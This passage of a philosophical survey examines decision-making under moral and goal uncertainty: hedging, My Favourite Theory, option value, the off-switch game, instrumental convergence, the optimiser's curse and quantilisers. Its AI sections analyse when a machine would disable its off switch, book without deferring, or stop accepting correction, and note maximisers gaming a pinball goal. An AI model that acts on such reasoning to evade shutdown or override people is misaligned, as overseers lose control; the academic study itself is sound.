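Hedgers often say that "do what really matters" is useless advice to someone who doesn't know what matters. Weatherson replies that their own advice has the same defect, because people can also be unsure how to hedge. In one example, an agent divides her credence between three theories, and an act is permissible on a theory if its score is zero or more:

| Act | Theory X (50%) | Theory Y (10%) | Theory Z (40%) | Chance of being permissible | Expected choiceworthiness |
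|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 60% | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 50% | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 40% | −1 |

She reads Ted Lockhart, who recommends the act most likely to be permissible, which is B. She then reads Sepielli, who recommends the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is D. Unable to decide between these rules, she adopts a third, which is never to do what either of them ranks last. That leaves C. But she could doubt this rule too, and would then need a fourth. Weatherson concludes that every theorist eventually imposes a standard that some sincere agent rejects, so it may as well be a standard about what is really valuable.

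Sepielli answers that this regress affects everyone who wants usable advice, including externalists. Suppose an asteroid has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping out humanity, and a million dollars would pay for a device to deflect it. Almost everyone would buy the device, but people can disagree about which general rule for handling risk justifies buying it. An externalist who recommends a rule for factual risk must therefore also say what to do when someone doubts that rule.

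Sepielli also thinks the regress is less of a problem than it seems. Rules at different levels may recommend different acts, but an agent never faces the conflict, because she follows a lower-level rule if she is certain of it and otherwise looks to the next level. As she goes up, the rules' recommendations are likely to converge. Even if they never settle on one act, they may all rank a small group of acts above the rest. He concedes that in some cases she will still have to take a leap of faith.

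This is a good answer to the charge that hedging never helps, but agreement between rules does not guarantee that they are right. In Weatherson's example, the right act is a fourth one, A. The agent thinks it is horrible, so any rule that relies on her credences will probably exclude it.

### Acts that are certain to be worse

In 2020, Abelard Podgorski argued that ignoring an agent's moral beliefs can lead externalists to recommend an act that is certain to be worse than an available alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can happen when the agent's moral and factual beliefs are not independent.

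For example, suppose Rita thinks it equally likely that only human welfare matters and that only animal welfare does. A friend who knows which group matters has put £100 in a sealed box addressed to a charity for the other group. Rita can either post the box or send £10 each to a charity for people and a charity for animals. As far as she knows, the box is equally likely to help either group.

If only humans matter, an externalist who combines that truth with Rita's even odds about the box will value posting it at 50 and sending the two gifts at 10. The values are the same if only animals matter. Either way, the externalist would tell Rita to post the box, although she is certain that this will do no good.

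An externalist could avoid this by asking what Rita would expect to find in the box *if the true theory were true*. The box would then be worth nothing. But the advice would depend on her beliefs about how the moral truth is connected with the box, so some of her moral beliefs would still matter. This concession is small and gives Martha no reason to refuse the steak.

Others defend the role of moral beliefs by appealing to conscientiousness. Someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong, but eats it anyway because it tastes better, seems open to criticism even if he turns out to have done nothing wrong. In 2014, Weatherson called such a person a hypocrite and said that abandoning morality for a trivial, selfish gain shows a bad character. But in *Normative Externalism* (2019), he argues that it is important for people to live up to the correct principles, not to their own, and denies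 that hypocrisy is a vice.

Huckleberry Finn is the standard example in Weatherson's favour. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong, and he is a better person for ignoring his principles. Conscientiousness therefore seems valuable in much the same way as skill at finding means to one's goals. It helps people whose principles are roughly sound, but it makes Max more dangerous.

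### Committing to the most probable theory

Other opponents of hedging accept that moral beliefs matter but think an agent should act on the theory she finds most likely. Edward Gracely proposed this view, known as *My Favourite Theory*, in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in 2014. It fits how many people describe themselves, for example as Kantians or utilitarians, and it doesn't require a way to compare value across theories.

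Some of this view's problems are easy to fix. If the agent's favourite theory permits every option, she can consult her second favourite. A tie between theories is more awkward. Someone split evenly between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view might sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by having him follow whichever of the tied theories he has violated less recently.

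The view that people should act on their favourite theory, the one they find most credible, depends on what counts as one theory, which is hard to say. MacAskill and Ord describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so on this view she should kill. Then she learns of a subtle distinction between two versions of utilitarianism and gives each 30% credence. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite at 40%, so on this view she should not kill, although she is still 60% sure that she ought to.

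Gustafsson and Torpman propose counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain that she will never face a choice on which their verdicts differ. MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who has a 2% credence in utilitarianism and a 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, which differ slightly in how much extra weight they give to people who are worse off. All 98 versions forbid an unequal distribution of resources that utilitarianism requires. Utilitarianism is her single most probable theory, so under Gustafsson and Torpman's proposal she must choose the unequal distribution even though she is 98% sure that it is wrong.

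The obvious remedy is *My Favourite Option*, choosing the act most likely to be right. This gives the intuitive answer for Sophie and Tracy, but it led Ursula, through a series of swaps, to an option worse on every theory than the one she started with. It also prevents Susan from splitting the drug between her two patients, because she is certain that splitting it is not the best option.

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson still rejects the objection about Tracy. If the objection assumes that she should do what is probably right, it relies on My Favourite Option. If it assumes that the 98 versions belong together, there must be some natural way of grouping theories, and his rule could use that grouping instead. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't specify what the natural grouping is.

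Gustafsson nevertheless gives up My Favourite Theory because of what happens over a series of choices. Suppose an agent is split evenly between two theories and knows that she will soon read an argument that raises her credence in one of them to 60%. She doesn't know which theory it will favour. Afterwards, she can either follow the favoured theory or compromise:

| What she does | Value on theory 1 | Value on theory 2 |
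|---|---|---|
| Follows theory 1, if the argument favours it | 5 | 1 |
| Follows theory 2, if the argument favours it | 1 | 5 |
| Compromises, in either case | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory requires her to follow whichever theory the argument favours. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The calculation is the same if theory 2 is true. Always compromising has a value of 4 on both theories. She therefore knows in advance that My Favourite Theory requires the plan with the lower expected value, whichever theory is true. This conclusion doesn't require an exchange rate between the theories, because it compares the two plans within each theory separately.

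She could avoid the problem by choosing a theory now and sticking to it whatever she reads. Gustafsson objects that a conscientious person doesn't ignore new moral evidence.

His argument also applies to several forms of hedging. When there are only two options, the Borda rule and equal variance also require her to follow the favoured theory each time. Unless she compares stakes, she knows only that the theories disagree at each choice and that one is slightly more likely. Hedgers who want to avoid the problem therefore have a strong reason to compare stakes between theories, which Hedden thinks is impossible.

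Despite its faults, My Favourite Theory gives a doubtful agent something she can act on, which externalism often fails to do. Harman describes Mary, who mistakenly thinks that a bad way of reasoning is a good one. Mary should not believe its conclusions, however sure she is of the method. That seems right, and it supports the externalist claim that thinking a standard correct doesn't make it so. But telling Mary to reason well won't help her if she can't tell which reasoning is good. Joan likewise may have no way to find out how much weight wealth deserves before the bank needs her answer. Even if she ought to take the job that is really better for her, she can't use that fact to choose between the offers.

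## The view that an agent unsure of its goals should learn and keep its options open

Joan would have less need of a rule for acting in doubt if the bank could wait a year for her answer. By then she might know how much wealth matters to her, and could take the better job. More generally, some economists and AI researchers recommend that an agent unsure of its goals put off choices it cannot reverse, find out more about what it wants, and avoid closing off options it may need.

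### What an open choice is worth

In the 1960s, the economist Tjalling Koopmans argued that people planning for the distant future should leave room for their preferences to change. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people choose between *menus*, or sets of options from which they will later pick one item. Someone has a preference for flexibility if she thinks a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and sometimes strictly prefers two menus combined to either one alone. If she already knew what she would pick, a menu with that item on it would be enough. Kreps proved that, given one further technical condition, such a person chooses as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued menus like this:

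V(menu) = sum over possible tastes of [probability of taste × value of the best item on the menu, given that taste]

Suppose Joan still thinks that wealth is equally likely to deserve a weight of 0.4 or 0.7, and that she will know which by next year. Her menus are then worth the following:

| Jobs she can still take next year | Best score if the weight is 0.4 | Best score if the weight is 0.7 | Value of the menu |
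|---|---|---|---|
| Bank job in the city | 54 | 72 | 63 |
| Job near home | 68 | 59 | 63.5 |
| Post at the local branch | 66 | 69 | 67.5 |
| Bank job and job near home | 68 | 72 | 70 |

The post at the local branch was the best hedge, but keeping the other two jobs open is worth 2.5 points more. Adding the branch post to those options would not make them worth more, because it is not the best job at either weight. So an agent that can wait and learn does not need a compromise. But if Joan would lose more than 2.5 points by going a year without either job, she should take the branch post now.

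Kreps's formula multiplies probabilities by values, so someone watching Joan choose between menus could not tell whether she thinks a taste is likely or thinks it would matter a lot. This resembles the problem of comparing stakes across moral theories. Ahn and Sarver (2013) show that an observer can separate the two by also watching what people later pick from their menus. They also describe how to recognise an agent who overlooked some of the tastes she turns out to have.

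Flexibility has an advantage over hedging when an agent cannot list its possible goals. Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, and *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended it with that reading in mind. Susan, the doctor who had never considered that a chimpanzee's welfare might matter, could not hedge against that possibility. But she could have put off an irreversible decision because she expected to learn something, without knowing what. To do so, she would have had to suspect that her view was incomplete. If Joan has come to treat her salary as the whole of a good life, she has no such suspicion, so she won't give up anything to keep the job near home available.

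More options can also make things worse. Dekel and his co-authors allow for people who prefer commitment, such as a diner who expects to be tempted by steak and so books a table at a restaurant that serves only salad. Kreps's formula counts every future taste in full, which makes sense if the later taste reflects something the person has learned. But if Joan expects a year among bankers to make her love money for its own sake, she has reason to turn the bank down now. Gallow adds that a longer menu takes more effort to choose from, and that people can resent someone who has more options than they do.

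### When learning cannot hurt

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. Thoma's boat inspection, which was worth 40, is an example. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the general result, which in words is:

sum over possible findings of [probability of finding × expected utility of the best act given that finding] ≥ expected utility of the best act now

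The proof works because the agent could always ignore the findings and do what it would have done anyway, which would give it the value on the right. Responding to the findings can only improve on that.

Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes the agent is certain that it will update its beliefs by *conditionalisation*, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and will then choose the best act. Finally, it assumes that learning uses no time, money or other resources, and does not change the agent's options or what it values.

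Even then, the information may be worth nothing. Suppose a free trial month would point Joan to the right weight 80% of the time. If it pointed to 0.4, the branch post would have an expected score of 66.6 and the job near home 66.2. If it pointed to 0.7, the branch post and the bank job would tie at 68.4. Either way, no job would have a higher expected score than the branch post, so she would gain nothing from the trial. If the trial were right 90% of the time, she would follow its result and gain about 1.15 points.

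Good's last assumption is also more likely to fail when someone is learning about a goal than about a boat. Inspecting a boat doesn't change its hull, but a month at the bank might change how much Joan cares about money. She could then mistake a new desire for one she already had.

### The off-switch game

AI researchers have applied this reasoning to machines that do not know what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that aims to do whatever is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. When it considers an action, it can switch itself off, take the action without giving her a chance to intervene, or *defer*, which means proposing the action and letting her either allow it or press the off switch.

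Suppose the machine thinks that the act has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Switching off is worth 0, and the person knows whether the act is good for her. The machine's options have these expected values:

- *Act:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- *Stop:* 0
- *Defer:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is better than acting by 4 points, the expected loss the person prevents by pressing the switch. In Kreps's terms, deferring keeps both acting and stopping on the menu until someone who knows the right taste can choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational and knows what she wants, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the act could be either good or bad for her.

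The machine should leave the switch exposed because a person's decision to press it is evidence that the act is bad. The machine's doubt alone would not be enough. If lightning, rather than a person, had a 50% chance of switching the machine off, leaving the switch exposed would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the machine should protect the switch and act.

A machine can also learn about a person's goals before it proposes anything. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a machine that learns how much butter someone likes in her risotto from her choices between pairs of recipes. Its estimate improves with more choices, although each choice shows only which recipe she prefers, not how strongly. In this model too, the machine leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she values. The paper extends the model to people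 who find some options incomparable. If Joan's goal is indeterminate, a machine that defers to her will get a decision, but it should not treat that decision as evidence of a weight that existed before she decided.

### People who make mistakes

The case for deferring weakens if the person might press the switch when the act is good or allow the act when it is bad. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a formula for this. If the person makes each mistake with probability *e*, then in the example above:

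value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

Acting is worth 2, so the machine should defer only if *e* is below 40%. If the machine were 99% sure the act was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9 − 10*e*, so it should defer only if *e* were below 1%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the machine should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

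This is often what we would want. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But a machine that wrongly rates its judgment above an adult's will also stop the adult from switching it off.

Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make asking worse than acting. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so he is 90% sure that she would want it. The expected value is 40 if he books without asking and 40.5 if he asks first. But if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer will be misleading, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself, he does better to book without asking.

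Rob satisfies all of Good's assumptions but can still be better off not asking, because he would have to defer to Alice's answer, which means giving up the option of overruling her. If he could learn her answer and then decide for himself, asking would never be worse than booking at once. With a 2% chance of error, he would book the hotel whatever she answered, so asking would be worth exactly as much as not asking. An agent that cares only about keeping its own options open therefore has a reason to listen to people but not to defer to them.

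In the original game, the machine would defer however strange its initial beliefs were, as long as it was not certain. Once people can make mistakes, its behaviour depends on those beliefs. Neth agrees that it looks reasonable for Rob to ignore Alice if she is more likely to be wrong than he is, provided his initial beliefs about her are reasonable. But this dependence on initial beliefs seems to be a serious problem, because people proposed uncertain machines when they did not know how to specify the right goal, and specifying the right initial beliefs about human goals is presumably just as hard.

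### Machines that would rather not know

Some agents don't value learning. Neth discusses theories of rational choice that let an agent give extra weight to an act's worst possible outcome. Such an agent may refuse free information because it might be misleading. An agent whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as single probabilities may refuse it too. Thoma argues that means-end rationality permits choices that don't maximise expected utility. If she is right, a machine could be rational and still prefer not to find out what people want.

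Even a machine that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will respond correctly to new evidence. Updating by conditionalisation takes so much computation that real machines can probably only approximate it. Neth has shown that an agent that has any doubt it will update correctly can sometimes have good reason to reject free information.

The proof covers only an idealised agent, though this doesn't mean that machines will usually refuse to learn. Neth sees a dilemma. Strong assumptions make it possible to prove that a machine will always defer, but they may be false of the machines people build, while weaker assumptions prove very little. Even a rare failure could matter if the act is irreversible. Neth takes one example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a machine stops climate change in a way that permanently turns the sky orange.

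### When each side knows something the other does not

A perfectly rational person can still make a poor decision if the machine knows something she doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of someone who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine knows whether it has legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

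| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the person does best to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an expected value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The best policy therefore has the machine act without asking half the time, even though its goals are exactly the person's and she never reasons badly.

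The machine could simply tell her which code it has. She would then allow only compatible code, and always deferring would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. Partial solutions are less reliable. Giving the person more information, giving the machine less, or letting them exchange short messages can mean that the machine defers less often under the best policy. Better information never lowers the payoff they share, so designers may have to choose between a machine that does more good and one that is easier to stop.

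### When the doubt fades

The more a machine learns, the less it gains by deferring. In the original example, if the machine assigns a probability *p* of at least 0.5 to the act being good, deferring is better than acting by 10 × (1 − *p*). The advantage is 4 when *p* is 0.6 but only 0.1 when *p* is 0.99. If the delay from asking reduced the payoff by 0.5, the machine would stop asking once it was more than 95% sure. It might become that sure by reading people's letters or watching what they buy, without ever having deferred.

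*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this view between Russell's research group at Berkeley and Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute objects that a machine that has learned everything it can about its goal has no further reason to let anyone correct it. The essay's example is a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The machine is unsure what that colour is and may welcome advice about it, but no answer about colour will make it doubt that people want paperclips.

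A machine that has correctly learned what people want does not need to defer to them. But trusting it to learn this assumes that the true goal was among the possibilities it considered, and that the evidence was good enough to identify it. If either assumption is false, the machine may become confident in the wrong goal and treat a person's "no" as a mistake. It would then have lost the uncertainty that protected people, without having found the error in its goal.

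### What agents with random goals would do

A machine that has stopped deferring will pursue whatever goal it has settled on. Bostrom thinks we can predict some of its behaviour without knowing that goal. According to his thesis of *instrumental convergence*, some things are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

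Gallow tests this thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires. No outcome is more likely than any other to suit her, and we can't infer how much she likes one from how much she likes another. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would save her life or make her rich.

When Sia has more than two options, her choices do show some patterns, including a bias towards acts with predictable results. The expected value of an act that could lead to many outcomes averages her likes and dislikes, so it is seldom very high or very low. An act with a single certain outcome is more likely to be either her favourite or her least favourite. In one of Gallow's illustrations with three acts, Sia chooses the most predictable act about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

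Sia is also biased towards acts that let her make more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, one on each of five days, and that taking a prize ends the game. If the prizes are all she cares about, she will take the first only if it is her favourite. The chance of that is 20%, so she has an 80% chance of waiting.

Gallow shows that a tendency to choose acts that lead to more choices would not necessarily make Sia, an agent with random desires, protect herself. Suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so her random desires make her more likely to play. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but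 they are very unlikely to pick either.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in instrumental convergence. He treats an agent's power as the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another position allows, and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to get it. Free information never reduces what an agent can bring about, so Tarsney's account also covers the case Good's theorem describes.

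Real choices rarely have this structure, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

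| The agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which position gives more power depends on the goal. Tarsney thinks this matters less if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Most agents would find that attractive unless they were already doing very well or had a lot to lose by trying. His results predict much less about what agents will do in a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for such control.

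Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because they allow for different goals. Gallow's agent, Sia, may care how an outcome comes about, so taking a prize by force and receiving it as a gift can be different outcomes for her. In most of Tarsney's analysis, the agent cares only about where it ends up, which makes it easier for one position to offer everything another does. Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, and that no kind of power would then be certain to attract every agent.

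### From useful power to dangerous power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these results fall far short of showing that machines are likely to disempower humanity. He separates three claims that are often conflated: that power may be useful for achieving many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue some power, and that many agents may pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and fairness.

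His main target is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They consider a machine that can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room from which it can reach several states. They swap the rewards between states in every possible way. For most of the resulting goals, the machine does better by staying on, because more of the high rewards are in states it can reach only that way.

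Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can never leave. By the same counting method, most goals now favour entering Dreamland. If that prediction is good, people can make machines safe by offering them a Dreamland. If it is bad, because a sensible machine would see that all those states are much alike, then the number of states is also weak evidence about shutdown.

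This is a strong objection to counting goals as though each were equally likely. Thorstad adds that real agents do not get their values at random. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it is not just luck that the numbers aren't reversed. The objection shows that machines' designers and training matter more than the number of goals the machines could have had, but it does not show that machines will have good values. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power still largely holds for machines whose values turn out badly.

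### Keeping one's own options or leaving other people theirs

The results about random goals describe what an observer should expect when he doesn't know what an agent wants. An agent that doesn't know what it wants has an even stronger reason to keep its options open. Suppose one of the five prizes is worth 10 to an agent and the others are worth nothing. If the agent knows it wants the third, it will give up nothing to keep the other four available. If it thinks each prize is equally likely to be the valuable one, taking one now has an expected value of 2, but keeping all five available until it finds out is worth 10, so it would give up as much as 8 to delay the choice. Advice meant to make an uncertain agent cautious can therefore make it acquisitive, since money and influence would help with almost any goal it might turn out to have.

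Keeping options open need not harm anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would accept whatever toppings another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having taken it from the others. But when people want different things and will not give way, one person can be sure of getting what she wants only if the others cannot stop her. Joan could keep her options open by accepting both job offers and withdrawing from one at the last minute, but the employer she let down would have turned away other applicants in the meantime.

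Gallow doubts that an agent seeking options would want to get rid of people, since people create choices as well as obstacles, and without them the agent might have fewer decisions to make. That may be so, but the agent could keep people around and still stop them from interfering with it.

The off switch shows the conflict clearly. A machine that disables it can still choose between acting and stopping, but the person can no longer stop the machine. A machine that defers leaves the final choice to her. In the original example, deferring gains the machine 4 points because its goal is to do what is best for her, and she knows what that is. Suppose instead that the act was worth 10 to the machine whatever she wanted, and that she still had a 60% chance of allowing it. Deferring would then be worth 6 and acting 10, so the machine would disable the switch. Being unsure of its own goals would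 not change this unless the machine thought she knew more about them than it did.

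## The view that an agent with possibly wrong goals should optimise less

Hedging and learning do not reliably protect an agent whose real goal is not among the goals it considers. Some writers therefore advise agents to reduce their *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly they select for high scores on the goal they pursue. An agent can do this without knowing what is wrong with its goal.

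### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Suppose Joan has ten job offers that would all be equally good for her. She estimates the value of each, with random errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and takes the job with the highest estimate. On average, she will overrate that job by about 1.54, even though none of her estimates is biased, because a job is more likely to come top if she has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in their 2006 paper of the same name. It grows with the number of options, from an average error of 0.85 with three options to about 2 with thirty (*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, 2011).

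The optimiser's curse shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.

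The curse is worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal (2026) simulated a choice between 30 charity programmes. Their true effects averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for half the programmes and 200 for the other, "speculative" half. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Ignoring the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

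A mistaken goal can have the same effect as a mistaken estimate. If Joan's idea of a good life is slightly wrong, part of the score of the job that fits it best probably comes from the mistake. But this alone doesn't mean that she should be less selective. Among programmes with errors of 50, the best-looking of ten saves about 138 lives on average, 34 fewer than estimated. The best-looking of a hundred saves about 224, 56 fewer than estimated. Searching harder widens the gap between the estimate and the result, but it also saves more lives. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether searching harder eventually does harm depends on how common very large errors are.

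### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior guess, made before looking at the evidence for that option:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the well-tested programmes have an α of 1 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8. With a prior guess of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. The speculative programmes have an α of 1 / (1 + 2²) = 0.2, so they need an estimate four times as high to match a well-tested one. After adjustment, the top estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. When choosing between the best-looking programme of each kind, titotal was right about 30% of the time before the adjustment and 75% of the time after it.

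These results depend on knowing both spreads. Outside a simulation, people observe only estimates, which mix the true effects with errors. Errors may also be correlated, or occasionally enormous. Partly because of these difficulties, the charity evaluator GiveWell does not correct for the curse explicitly. It does, however, multiply the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes largely from one experiment. As titotal points out, correcting for the curse can introduce new errors.

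Shrinking also does little to correct a mistake that affects every option in the same way. If Joan's measure of a good life leaves out her family, and she is equally unsure of all her estimates, she will shrink them all by the same factor, and the bank job will still rank first.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of *satisficing* in the 1950s. A satisficer decides what would be good enough and takes the first option that reaches that level. Simon was mainly concerned with people's limited information and ability to calculate, but satisficing may also help someone with a slightly wrong goal. If Joan takes the first job with a decent salary instead of looking for the highest salary, she is less likely to end up in a job that pays extraordinarily well because it leaves no time for anything else.

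How much this helps depends on the threshold Joan sets. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) shows that people also tend to overvalue options they choose for passing a threshold. Suppose every job is worth zero, Joan's errors have a standard deviation of 1, and she accepts the first job she estimates at more than 1. She will overrate it by about 1.53 on average, almost as much as if she had chosen the best-looking of ten. If she instead accepts the first job she estimates above zero, the average error falls to about 0.8.

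Satisficing also doesn't determine which good-enough option an agent will take. An agent that only has to make £1 million might build a machine that makes as much money as possible, since that would be a very reliable way to pass the threshold.

Setting upper limits as well as lower ones is one way to rule out such extremes. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that try to bring the expected totals on several measures within a target set. They never combine the measures into one score, and they use safety and performance criteria to choose among the policies that qualify. Joan might aim for a wealth score between 60 and 80 and a family score between 50 and 70. The post at the local branch, with 72 and 62, would qualify, while the bank job in the city would fall outside both ranges. But she could set a target for family time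 only if she already knew that family time mattered.

### Sampling from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a kind of satisficing with a mathematical guarantee. A *quantiliser* starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely people would be to take each action in its position. It ranks the actions by expected utility under its goal, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

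MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, uses the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose one in every 10,000 trades that people ordinarily make would cause a crash, and that profits follow a normal distribution:

| How the machine picks a trade | Average profit, in standard deviations above an ordinary trade | Chance of a crash |
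|---|---|---|
| At random from ordinary trades | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.75 | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.67 | At most 1 in 100 |
| The most profitable trade | Higher still | Up to 100% |

The limits in the last column hold because a quantiliser never takes an action more than 1/*q* times as often as it occurs in the original distribution. Even if all the trades that cause crashes are among the most profitable 10%, keeping only that 10% makes them ten times as common. The same holds for any other harm, including one nobody anticipated, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times its ordinary level. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better on the goal. Going from the top 10% of trades to the top 1% raises the average profit by about half but multiplies the maximum possible risk of a crash by ten.

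*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. Someone who picks at random will probably get a good apple without inspecting any, but someone who selects hard for the wrong quality might pick the rotten one. Quantilising also makes the agent less likely to hand its decisions over to a maximiser, as long as people in its position rarely do so. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, favour such designs over relying on training alone to give a machine the right values.

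The guarantee is weaker for a series of choices. Suppose causing a crash takes three particular steps, and a person has a 1% chance of taking each one, independently of the others. The chance of a person taking all three is one in a million. A machine that picks each step from the top 10% could take each one 10% of the time, so its chance of taking all three could be one in a thousand. This is a thousand times the ordinary risk, whereas the limit for a single choice is ten times. Picking from the top 10% of complete plans would restore the tenfold limit, but the machine would need a distribution of the complete plans that people ordinarily follow.

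The guarantee also depends on how the goal is wrong. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the value of an action into the part the machine's goal includes and the part it leaves out. If the omitted part can do only limited good, quantilising offers the best guarantee. If it can do unlimited good but only limited harm, either copying people or maximising offers a better one. If it can do unlimited good or harm, only copying people is safe. For example, a doctor may end each appointment by asking whether anything else is wrong, which takes time and very occasionally saves a life. A quantiliser that ranked appointments by speed could drop the question that made ordinary practice acceptable.

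Carey tested quantilisers in three simple simulated tasks, including a pinball game where a machine can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, a machine trained to maximise its stated goal exploited a flaw in that goal. The quantilisers did better than the maximisers by the true measure, but they clearly beat machines that simply copied people in only one task, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theory offered a guarantee for one task, but not the one where the quantilisers did best. These are small experiments, but they suggest that much of the benefit may come from copying people rather than from selecting the best of what they do.

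Quantilising is only as safe as the ordinary behaviour it starts from, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy distribution of behaviour would come from. A quantiliser that learned from the ordinary behaviour of slaveholders could do ten times as much harm as they did and still be within its limit.

### Pessimism about the unfamiliar

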